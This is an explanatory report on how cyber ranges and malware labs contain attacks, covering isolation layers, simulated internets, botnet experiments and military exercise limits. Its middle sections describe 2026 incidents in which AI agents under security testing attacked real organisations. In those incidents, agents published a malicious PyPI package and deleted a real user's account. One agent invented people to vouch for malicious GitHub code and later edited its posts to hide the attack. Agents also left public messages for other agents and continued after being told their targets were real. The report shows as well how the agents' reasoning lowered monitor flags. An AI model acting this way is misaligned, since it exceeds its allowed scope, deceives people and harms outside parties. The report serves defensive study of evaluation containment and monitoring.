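
An attack that works on a range would usually work on a real network with the same flaws. DARPA avoided this problem in 2016 by inventing an operating system for its contest, but a range that copies a company's network needs real software, so its operators have to control where traffic can go. Before AI agents, range operators relied on five kinds of protection, often combining several.

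### Five layers and what they cost

| Layer | How it contains an attack | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | No cable or radio link joins the range to another network | Online services don't work, and staff have to carry in updates and data |
| No route out | The range shares hardware with other networks, but switches and hypervisors pass no traffic between them | Online services don't work |
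| One filtered gateway | All outgoing traffic goes through one machine, which allows only listed connections | Anything not on the list fails, and an attacker may notice |
| Simulated internet | Stand-ins inside the range answer requests for outside sites | The copies are incomplete and soon out of date |
| People who can stop the exercise | Referees watch the attackers and halt anything dangerous | Attackers have to avoid systems that a real intruder would use |

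Physical separation is the strongest layer because no mistake in a settings file can undo it, but people still carry laptops and memory sticks in and out.

Blocking the route in software is cheaper but easier to undo by accident. An engineer might connect a virtual network to the internet to install an update, then forget to disconnect it. Private addresses are not enough to isolate the machines either. Routers on the public internet don't forward traffic to these addresses, but a gateway can translate them into public ones, as most office and home gateways do.

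A gateway lets operators record and inspect everything that leaves the range, but a permitted service can allow more than they intended. If the wholesaler's range can reach a public website to download software, an attacker may also be able to upload something there.

Several layers of isolation help only if one mistake can't disable them all. *To Simulate or Replicate* (Porter, 2025) describes ranges on which students faced real attack software. Porter controlled the name servers and the routes, then tested whether any route leaked. Those tests led him to use three firewalls, two inside the range and one at the laboratory's border. If a single script had configured all three, one error could have opened them all.

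### How to assemble a simulated internet

*TopGen*, an open-source program for exercise networks, imitates websites, name servers and mail servers on a single computer. A builder sets it up in five steps:

1. **Copy websites.** A script downloads each site on a list, including everything a browser needs to display it. Wikipedia's main site takes about 15 minutes, and a long list can take weeks. The script needs the real internet, so the builder runs it before sealing the range.
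2. **Create certificates.** Public authorities won't certify somebody else's domain, so *TopGen* creates its own authority, which signs a certificate for every copied site.
3. **Set up name servers.** These translate names into addresses. *TopGen* imitates the servers at the top of the internet's naming system and public ones such as Google's, at the address 8.8.8.8.
4. **Set up mail.** The builder lists the mail domains and accounts, and *TopGen* creates them.
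5. **Take over the addresses.** The computer adopts the address of every server it imitates, and the range's routers send all outgoing traffic to it.

When a simulated clerk at the wholesaler opens a supplier's website, the desktop looks up the site's name and gets an address assigned to the *TopGen* computer. That computer returns a copy of the page with a certificate in the supplier's name.

*GreyBox* adds the network in between. It runs 69 simulated backbone routers on one machine and delays traffic according to the real distances between their locations. An attacker who traces the route to a distant site sees a plausible series of routers. The last one passes the traffic to the *TopGen* computer over a link with no delay.

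Certificates are the easiest way to tell that the range's websites are imitations. A machine's browser will warn about every secure site unless the range's own certificate authority is installed. The builder can install it on the wholesaler's desktops, but attackers who bring their own machines will see the warnings. Anyone who inspects the certificates will find that the same unknown authority issued them for a bank, a newspaper and a search engine.

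Nobody can log in to the copied sites, and their news ends on the day they were copied. They all run on the same web server program, which a scan may reveal. Missing sites are a bigger problem for a test because an attacker may need a tool from one of them.

Real addresses, like real domain names, can lead to real systems if the range is connected to the outside. According to *GreyBox*'s documentation, the address 8.8.8.8 takes programs inside the simulation to an imitation name server, but it takes programs elsewhere on the same computer to Google's real one if the computer still has an internet connection.

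### Reserved names and addresses

Internet standards set aside some names and addresses so that examples can't affect anybody. RFC 2606 reserves names ending in .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost, along with example.com, example.net and example.org. RFC 5737 reserves three blocks of 256 addresses for documentation, and networks should not carry traffic to them. If traffic escapes a range, an attack on a .test name has no real target, because public name servers will answer that the name doesn't exist.

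Designers often avoid these names because they are easy to recognise. Porter used the reserved names and addresses in a sample file for his tool, but advised readers to change them because a .test name "just does not look convincing in logs". A trainee who sees one knows immediately which entries belong to the exercise. An AI model has probably seen the reserved names in many manuals and may recognise them too. The 768 documentation addresses are also too few to imitate an internet with thousands of servers, each with its own address.

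In his own ranges, Porter used the known addresses of real attackers so that the logs resembled those of a real intrusion. Fixed routes and firewall rules kept the traffic inside. Using real addresses makes the firewalls more important, because a leak would send traffic to a criminal's server.

An invented domain ending is a compromise, because the body that manages internet names could one day approve it for public use. The US National Security Agency used one in its Cyber Defence Exercise for military academies. NSA's *Network Specification 2016* (2016) gave each academy a domain ending in .bluenet, which the public internet doesn't use. The academies' name servers forwarded requests for outside names to the exercise headquarters, which also ran a certificate authority and supplied software updates, so students could practise ordinary administration without the online services they would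 normally use.

Made-up .com names look more natural, but a real firm may already own them or register them later. A tester who wants such a name can register it first, so that any leaked request reaches a domain the tester owns.

### A botnet in a sealed laboratory

Researchers who study botnets face a harder problem than most range operators because their software comes from criminals and is designed to contact real machines. Calvet, Davis and colleagues (2010), in *The case for in-the-lab botnet experimentation*, chose to isolate the malware completely. They rejected shared testbeds such as DETER for this work because malware might break through barriers that exist only in software.

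The researchers' cluster of 98 servers, which cost $1 million according to SC Media, had no connection to other networks. It stood behind reinforced doors with cameras and motion detectors. They sent commands over a second set of switches so that this traffic wouldn't disturb their measurements.

The cluster ran a rebuilt version of Waledac, a spam botnet, with about 30 virtual machines per server. The botnet had 2,300 bots that sent spam and 500 "repeaters" that passed messages between the bots and their controllers. A command server with eight extra addresses brought the total to 2,809 nodes.

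The eight addresses belonged to Waledac's real control network. The malware contained a signed list of them, which the researchers couldn't alter without the criminals' private key, so they gave their own server the same addresses. If the network had leaked, the bots could have reported to the criminals instead. The researchers also wrote a replacement command server, based on messages they had observed in the real botnet, and set up name and mail servers for the bots.

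Calvet and colleagues then tried to take over the botnet by filling the bots' contact lists with fake repeaters. Before the attack, the bots sent about 13,200 emails a minute. The researchers ran the attack three times each against 25, 100 and 200 repeaters. Spam fell drastically within about an hour in every case, and attacking 25 repeaters (5% of them) worked about as well as attacking 200. On the real botnet, the first attempt might have alerted the owners, and nobody could have repeated it under the same conditions.

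Running the command server also taught the researchers about its design. They had assumed that Waledac's owners made a mistake by using one encryption key for all bots for about ten months. But their own server couldn't keep up when it had to encrypt separately for each bot, so they now suspected the choice was deliberate.

Complete isolation limited what the experiment could show. The researchers had to work out how the botnet operated before they could rebuild it, so the method can't reveal new orders that criminals send. They also admitted that their imitation of the internet was simplistic. It lacked realistic delays, and computers didn't join and leave the botnet as people switched them on or removed the infection. Nobody played the botnet's owner, so the experiment showed only that the attack works when the owner doesn't fight back.

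### GQ

Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe GQ, a "malware farm" of deliberately infected machines behind one gateway, which they had run for six years. They let malware contact its real controllers to see the orders that criminals were sending.

Whenever an infected machine opens a connection, the gateway sends the details to a separate containment server, which forwards the connection, slows it down, drops it, redirects it to another destination, reflects it to a stand-in inside the farm, or rewrites its contents. A further filter limits how many connections can leave, whatever the containment server decides.

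The researchers start by blocking all outbound traffic from a new piece of malware. They run it and redirect its traffic to a server that accepts everything but gives no meaningful reply. From what the malware tried to send, they work out which traffic fetches its commands and allow only that. For instance, they might permit only web requests whose addresses follow a particular pattern, because allowing all web traffic would also let out attacks on websites. They repeat the process until the malware receives commands but can't carry them out against anyone.

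In one activity report, GQ forwarded 682 connections from a machine infected with Grum, another spam program, to the program's controller. It reflected the machine's 144,997 mail connections to a stand-in, so fewer than 1 in 200 of these connections reached the outside.

This caution proved justified in 2008, when the researchers studied machines that relayed messages for the Storm botnet. GQ's stand-in server received attempts to log in to other people's websites and insert malicious code, although articles at the time often said the relays did nothing malicious themselves. A looser rule based on the common view of Storm would have let these attacks through.

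In June 2009, GQ also ran Waledac, and the bots stopped working when the stand-in mail server didn't reply with Google's usual greeting. The researchers therefore allowed one harmless test message to a Gmail server. Soon afterwards, a public blacklist of suspected spam sources listed their machines, because the bots had greeted Google's server with an unusual word that Google recognised and reported. The researchers stopped allowing even test messages, and later changed the stand-in to fetch the greeting from the real mail server and pass it on to the bots.

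Kreibich and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes a lot of manual work and that suppliers sometimes mislabel malware, so the rules for one family may not fit a sample with that name. GQ had no tool to verify that the rules worked as intended, so the researchers relied on hourly and daily reports and on checking blacklists. They believed they could prevent harm until control traffic and attacks became impossible to tell apart. An AI agent with internet access is already close to that point, because it can use ordinary web requests both to read documentation and to attack a website.

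Live contact also makes experiments harder to repeat. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that malware's behaviour depends on outside servers that the researcher doesn't control. If the criminals shut down their server between two runs, the same program will behave differently.

### Limits on both the experiment and the testbed

GQ's researchers had to treat their malware as a hostile program that they couldn't change. DETER's users often wrote or modified the attack software themselves, so its operators could also rely on limits on the experiment. *A two-constraint approach to risky cybersecurity experiment management* (Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues, 2008) describes a method in which the researcher accepts limits on the experiment and the operators set limits on the testbed. The two sets of limits together must guarantee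 safety, but neither has to be sufficient alone.

One example is a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The researcher writes the worm to delete itself unless it receives a "heartbeat" message every 30 seconds. The operators send the heartbeat inside the testbed and block it at the border, so a copy that escapes deletes itself.

However, a fast worm could spread far in 30 seconds, and if every new copy started its own 30-second clock, the worm might never die out. Wroclawski and colleagues therefore also limit the worm to one message after each heartbeat. A copy inside the testbed might still infect one outside machine, but the outside copy never receives a heartbeat, so it can't send anything before it dies.

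The added rule would ruin a study of how fast the worm spreads, though it might not matter in a study of how it chooses targets. To study speed, the researcher could instead restrict the worm to a small range of private addresses, which prevents escape but makes it impossible to study large-scale target selection. Writing down each limit lets researchers see which results it would distort, which a general ban on risky experiments would not do.

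The guarantee also depends on whether the worm really follows its rules. Wroclawski and colleagues describe four grounds for believing that it does:

- **Belief.** The researcher understands the program and expects it to behave. They accept this alone only when the risk is very low.
- **Construction.** A tool generates the program with the limit built in.
- **Verification.** Somebody, or an analysis program, checks the code.
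- **Enforcement.** Something outside the program imposes the limit, for example by restricting its access to the operating system.

Instructing an AI agent to stay within its scope doesn't guarantee that it will. Testers can't read a model's code to check whether it will obey, as they could with a short worm, so they have to rely much more on enforcing the scope.

The plan for DETER, a testbed with about 370 machines for experiments, was to put each experiment on its own virtual network. Any traffic to the internet would pass through machines that filtered, inspected and recorded it. If an experiment broke its limits, the software might email the researcher or shut the experiment down. If the testbed's own protection failed, the whole facility would stop, because that protection was never supposed to fail.

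The 2008 paper is a proposal and reports no results. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a project to build the model into DETER. Kreibich and colleagues wrote in 2011 that DETER's operators and researchers agreed on a containment policy for each experiment, which suggests at least the basic idea survived.

### Scope, referees and stop signals

Filters can't tell whether an attacker is allowed to attack a machine inside the range, so organisers also write rules. For the wholesaler's range, they might look like this:

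| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Every machine in the wholesaler's four segments |
| Forbidden targets | The scoring computers, the hypervisors, the simulated internet's servers and anything outside the range |
| Forbidden actions | Sending traffic through any connection that leads out of the range, even if it is open by mistake |
| Doubtful cases | Stop and ask the white team before continuing |
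| Stop signal | Anyone can call a halt, attackers stop at once, and the green team disconnects the gateway |
| Real-world contacts | A named person at the hosting company and one in the organisers' own security team |

The rule about open connections is necessary because a real intruder would use them. Without the rule, a red team that finds a forgotten link to the internet could reasonably think it was part of the exercise.

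In the Cyber Defence Exercise, a representative of the white team, the referees, worked with each academy. NSA required every academy to give the white team two connections to its network, one outside the firewall for diagnosis and one inside for messages, and forbade the red team to attack either. An attacker who shut down these connections would leave the referees unable to follow the exercise or send instructions.

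Organisers also need to warn the people who defend real networks nearby, a step the military calls deconfliction. If a hosting company sees attack traffic between its customers' machines, it may shut down the range or call the police. More dangerously, defenders who know about an exercise may ignore a real intrusion because they think it is part of the exercise. Organisers can reduce both risks by sharing the exercise's dates and network addresses and giving defenders a number to call. DETER's plan to record outside traffic along with the names of users and experiments would also let operators trace a complaint to a particular experiment.

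Human referees are too slow to stop some attacks. The Slammer worm reached most of its victims within about ten minutes, so it could have done much of its damage before a referee found the right number to call. Fast attacks need an automatic stop, as in DETER's plan, and referees can handle the cases that need judgement.

### Did exercises affect real systems before 2025?

There appears to be no well-documented public case from before 2025 in which an attack escaped from a closed range and damaged a real system. The nearest documented incident is GQ's Waledac message, which left through a connection the researchers had deliberately opened and led only to a blacklisting. The Storm attacks never left the farm. Researchers on another project, Botlab, stopped analysing new malware because they feared that even a harmless-looking message could make other bots send harmful traffic.

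The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that ranges were safe. Military and commercial operators have little reason to publish their failures, and a small leak may go unnoticed. Even GQ's researchers, who recorded all traffic in and out of their farm, learned from someone else's blacklist that a message they had allowed out had caused trouble. Most human attackers on ranges also knew the rules and could be held responsible for breaking them, unlike the AI agents that reached real systems in 2026.

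## How did AI agents in tests reach real systems in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the UK's AISI disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during security tests. In most of these cases the agents didn't need to break out of the test environment, because the test machines had a working internet connection. The connection was open by mistake at Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, and on purpose at AISI. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), several models in an OpenAI test used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

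Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all ran the tests without the filters that normally stop these models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure the models' full capabilities. That left the network as the main barrier between the models and real systems.

### Irregular's open connection

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag challenges in which the agent had to break into a fictional company's machine. Anthropic's prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were online.

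After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, at three organisations. Anthropic missed a case from January because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It found that case in August and reported it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from outside security testing, and found nothing else as serious.

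Four of the six runs came from one challenge, for which Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time on the intended target without finding the flag. It then widened its search, found the real company's website and attacked it instead. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in the run Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

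In another challenge, Claude Mythos 5 read instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. The agent published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One firm's system leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the firm's live database.

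The other two cases began when the agent lost access to its target. In one, the challenge automatically shut down its target machine after 24 hours, while an internal Anthropic research model was still working on it. The model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet looking for the machine and broke into one company's application. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it ended up with administrator access to a stranger's machine.

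Models from other developers made the same mistake about the company name. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models exploited the real website, then found and used credentials for it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models were affected too. However, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had hacked third parties during its own tests.

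Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks invented names, but that this domain was not widely known. It also warns that somebody can register a matching domain after a test is built. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are different faults and that Irregular never said which one occurred. Irregular's proposed remedy, checking names again before each run, only addresses the second. A name with a reserved ending, such as .example, could not have matched anyone's domain.

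### AISI's deliberate access

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

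Most of the actions were part of a sustained attempt by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. The agent invented people to vouch for the change, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

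GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less aggressive. It registered accounts with outside services, and it exposed a server on its own test machine to the internet. The server held attack code meant for the range. OpenAI reports that the set-up did not work.

### How often it happened

| Tester | Runs in the count | Runs that went wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search | 141,006 | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
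| Irregular | "Advanced simulations", number not given | Not given | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| AISI | 122 | 10 | About 1 in 12 |

These rates measure different things. Anthropic counted runs in which it thought an agent could have reached the internet, and did not say how many had an open connection. An agent can't attack outside systems without a connection, so the rate among agents that had one may be much higher than 1 in 23,500.

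The length of a run also matters. Irregular found that the incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a simulation, and each of Anthropic's seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An incident rate that combines many short runs with long ones therefore understates the risk of the long ones.

AISI found that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, but this figure comes from one evaluation with a faulty prompt, and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these messages, so some of the agents that went wrong may have been following another agent's lead. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Resetting the range could not have removed the messages or the token.

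Opus 4.7 also found accounts on the real company's system with names like those CTF players would create. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them.

### Prompts that set no limits

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases listed the systems the agent was allowed to attack or limited where it could look for the flag. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and several off-limits systems, but did not explain what the agents could do on the internet. The scope for the bicycle-parts wholesaler would have covered both situations because it rules out every connection out of the range.

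Anthropic's later experiments give some reason to doubt its July view that a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped at once in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. Without the message, it never stopped.

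An agent that reads the scope at the start, before committing to a plan, may take it more seriously than these replays suggest. But the Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions, so if an instruction's effect fades within three turns, one given at the start probably wouldn't last through the run.

### Tasks that seemed impossible

In three of Anthropic's four cases, the agents went outside the test environment after failing at their task within it. In two of those cases, they had lost their target. A health check would have caught both failures, and a person or program could then have ended the run.

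In a number of AISI's runs, a related mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI believes that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, but also reports that some agents broke rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

Letting agents quit when a test environment fails seems to help. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. The model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. But when the replay started later, while the model was already deciding whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of cases. The January agent had also tried to abort, and it tried seven more times after its first attempt failed.

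The PyPI case involved a different fault. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a package was the challenge's intended solution, but finds it plausible. If it was, the range needed its own mock registry and no connection to outside networks, so that the correct solution could not affect anyone outside. Designers who include a clue pointing to a public service should expect the agent to try to use that service.

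### Logs in which real harm looked like normal play

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the attacks while they were happening. The January case went undetected until August, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. AISI discovered its incident within three days, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through the Tor anonymity network, and then stopped everything within about an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

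Irregular argues that such monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are meant to be full of attacks, and most tools flag the permitted attacks along with the forbidden ones. Anthropic's tests of its own monitors support this. The classifiers that normally block cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three main transcripts, including many from before the agent had reached the internet. Flags this frequent don't show a tester when the agent has started attacking a real system.

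A more selective monitor misses too much. Anthropic tried one that judges each action before it happens. It would have blocked 66% of the Mythos 5 agent's actions and 55% of the Opus 4.7 agent's, but only 7% of the research model's. It is instructed to leave ordinary CTF activity alone, which may be why it let so much through.

The agents' explanations can also mislead a monitor. Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

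Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that telling these things apart is essentially Irregular's job, and a problem to solve before selling tests. The criticism is fair for a range that is supposed to be sealed, because any connection to an outside address is a fault there, whether it carries an attack or a software update. A monitor can detect the fault from the traffic's destination, without understanding what the agent is doing. That rule would not have worked for AISI, which had itself allowed outside connections.

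### What the agents took to be real

Range builders try to make their imitations convincing, so an agent that finds a realistic company website on a range can reasonably assume that the organisers put it there. Anthropic wrote in July that a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence that the target is outside the simulation. The prompts, which stated that there was no internet, made it even easier to mistake a real site for a simulated one.

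Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities and partly because the date was 2026. The certificates were genuine, but an attacker on a range that uses *TopGen* would also see unfamiliar authorities, and a current date may look invented to a model whose training data ended earlier.

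The three models in Anthropic's first disclosure responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then argued itself out of the idea.
- The research model, the newest of the three, eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped.

Anthropic noted that this pattern would fit the idea that more advanced models behave better, but cautioned that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Later replays made the third case look less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic can't tell whether it would have stopped later in the others.

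Anthropic also withdrew part of its first interpretation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, reasoning that the agents had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying.

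One piece of its evidence is that separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each output from the run on its own, judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the separate copies had not seen the earlier context, and a person told that an exercise is sealed would also take lifelike details as part of a realistic simulation.

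Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, with changes that made the surroundings look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. It stopped using its original route only when a line was added stating outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

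When asked during the attack, Opus 4.7 said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also claimed to be authorised 75% of the time, usually explaining that a real company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers. Adding a domain record that showed an established business did not change its behaviour, but clear prohibitions did. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model touched the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

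AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its first analysis found mixed evidence. A later review by AISI and Anthropic is less favourable to Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even when the investigators told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The model's persistence partly conflicts with the PyPI experiment, in which a plain statement did stop the original attack. Whether an agent stops may depend on how far it has already gone.

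Anthropic then built simulated versions of the failed CTF tasks to test whether its newer models would behave better. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet. Anthropic is also judging its own models, although it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

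### Did the tests need the internet?

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test because real attackers use the internet. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports this argument along with security specialists' criticism that the testers had failed to design their environments securely.

The argument has some force, but it doesn't apply to Irregular's case. Its tests were supposed to be offline, and the developers had told the agents that they were, so the open connection was not part of a plan to make the tests more realistic. Matthew Mittelsteadt, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet in such tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and suggested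 that following existing best practices may no longer be enough. Irregular has cut off all internet access until it has a new way to contain the models, according to Semafor's source.

AISI's case is the better test of the argument, because AISI gave access deliberately and for the reason Irregular describes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network traffic. Given that the safety filters were also off, he found the attacks entirely unsurprising. AISI has largely accepted the point about access, explaining that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It already restricted network traffic in all its other evaluations, and it now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

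The agents could have downloaded tools without being able to open accounts, post code or write to strangers. GQ's approach to malware was to block all traffic at first and then allow only what was necessary. This would have prevented most of what AISI's agents did, but it would also have made the tests somewhat less realistic. A human attacker might well try to deceive a software maintainer, and testers can learn whether an agent on a filtered range would do the same only if the range includes simulated maintainers.

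## What have exercises failed to show because the range was artificial?

Rules that keep an exercise safe or affordable also keep it from showing some of what a real attack would reveal. The US military has published an unusually long record of these gaps. Since fiscal 2003, on orders from Congress, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has assessed how well military commands withstand cyberattacks during their major exercises. It pays for red teams that imitate foreign hackers and for analysts who study the results.

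Many of these exercises run on the military's working networks, where the machines, users and data are real but the rules are artificial. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2023, the office uses ranges for attacks that may be unsuitable for those networks. Organisers therefore often have to choose between a mild attack on a real network and a severe attack on a copy.

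Seven simplifications are common, and each leaves a question open:

| Simplification | What the exercise can't show |
|---|---|
| Organisers forbid attacks that would disrupt other training | Whether the unit could keep working under a severe attack |
| Referees announce the effect of an attack | How far the damage would spread and how long repairs would take |
| The attack lasts days instead of months | Whether defenders would notice a slow, quiet intruder |
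| The attacker starts inside the network | How hard it is to get in |
| Organisers plant many weaknesses | How often an attacker would find one on an ordinary network |
| Defenders know that an attack is coming | How soon they would notice one on an ordinary day |
| The network has few or no real users | How often people would fall for a trick, or report one |

### Attacks that organisers don't allow

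In fiscal 2015, red teams were often in a position to disrupt the missions that commands were practising. According to DOT&E's *FY15 Cybersecurity*, exercise organisers seldom let them attack as fully as an advanced enemy would, so DOT&E had little data on the scope and duration of such attacks. The organisers had many other training goals and feared that a cyberattack would distract from those goals or make them impossible to reach.

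DOT&E repeated the finding in its fiscal 2021 review, *Cyber Assessment Program*, which drew on exercises from the previous seven years. It warned that the restrictions give troops and their leaders "a false sense of confidence", because units that never practise under a realistic attack will be slow to detect one and poor at responding.

The attackers were also weaker than the ones they imitated. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described a widening gap between military red teams and state hackers in fiscal 2019. Two years later, the office said the most frequent shortcomings were too little time on the network, limited tools and techniques, unrealistic rules of engagement and a lack of planning for a whole campaign. Contracts with commercial cloud companies also prevented the military from independently testing infrastructure that held classified data, so a command could do well in an exercise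 without anyone having attacked the systems that held its most sensitive files.

The organisers have understandable reasons for limiting cyberattacks. DOT&E acknowledged that a five-day exercise is barely long enough to confirm that staff can do their basic jobs. If a red team cut communications on the first morning, hundreds of people might spend the week waiting for engineers. But DOT&E argued that commands should expect cyberattacks in every critical mission, so a rehearsal without them leaves out a normal condition of war. It proposed a "fight-through objective", which would make continuing the mission under attack one of the goals of the exercise, and later called for one in every major exercise.

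Exercises have been slow to become more realistic. In fiscal 2023, leaders at several commands began to replace "training exercises" with more realistic "mission rehearsals". DOT&E still wanted exercises to include a wider range of disruptive effects in its *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025). According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E was still working to expand the effects that organisers approve, without creating undue risk to real missions.

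These public reviews don't report how many attacks organisers refused, and the detailed reports on individual commands are classified. DOT&E also uses the same documents to ask for more red-team funding, so it has an interest in stressing the red teams' limits. But in making this complaint, the office also admits that its own data is incomplete, and it has done so for a decade under several directors.

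### Effects that referees announce

If organisers won't let an attack happen, exercise controllers can write its consequences into the scenario. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, specialists attached to the attacking side worked out how the red teams' network access would have affected the mission, and the controllers added some of these effects to the scenario. For example, if a red team took over a supply server, the controllers might announce that fuel deliveries had stopped.

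When referees declare that an attack has stopped fuel deliveries, staff can practise finding fuel elsewhere. But nobody learns whether the attack would have stopped the deliveries, whether the backup system would have worked or how long the repair would have taken. If a later account says the attack halted supplies for two days, that figure is the referees' estimate.

In fiscal 2015, exercise organisers often refused to let the opposing force use stolen data to carry out simulated physical strikes. A real enemy who had read a unit's plans might know where to aim. When an exercise ignores the theft, losing the plans looks harmless, and commanders may conclude that they can protect their plans less.

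Announced effects are a reasonable choice when the exercise is about decisions. Davis and Magrath note that several simulated ranges model only the high-level impact of attacks, which avoids the question of whether a detailed simulation would behave like the real thing. DOT&E took this approach in a wargame first run during the African Lion exercise in 2024. The wargame lets leaders make real decisions about network degradation that organisers do not generally permit in training exercises, although the damage is still assumed.

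Testers can sometimes cause a safe version of the effect instead. DOT&E and its partners developed tools that reproduce the effects of an attack on the transponders that help others tell whether a military aircraft is friend or foe. The tools work on aircraft flying during an exercise, so crews have to deal with the fault themselves. When the office used its data on such faults in a major exercise in fiscal 2024, it found weaknesses in both ordinary computer networks and radio links. Causing a fault takes more work than announcing one, but it lets observers measure the crew's reaction.

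### Days instead of months

Military exercises and tests usually last one or two weeks. A red team with so little time has to search quickly, which makes it easier to detect, and it can't wait for an administrator to make a mistake. DOT&E therefore began to support red teams that work on live networks over long periods.

In fiscal 2015, one of these teams found an important weakness in networks supporting US Pacific Command while working outside any formal test or exercise. It gave the owners the technical details, helped them find a solution and later checked that the repair had worked. DOT&E believes that flaws like this might otherwise have gone undetected. That is plausible, but nobody ran a short exercise on the same networks to see whether it would have missed the flaw.

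A deadline also makes results ambiguous. The US Army's main red team took part in more than 200 events in fiscal 2018, and DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* reported a growing number of cases in which the team needed more time to reach its objectives. The defences may have improved, or the attackers may have faced larger networks in the same few days. If the exercise ends at a fixed time, either could give the defenders a win.

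The military doesn't have enough people for longer tests. In fiscal 2021, its long-running operations covered six commands, but DOT&E called them more "part-time" than persistent because planners and operators were scarce. By fiscal 2024, the operations covered seven commands and one service's network, but the red teams had lost many of their most experienced members, and DOT&E expected the recovery to take many years.

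### Starting inside, on a network full of weaknesses

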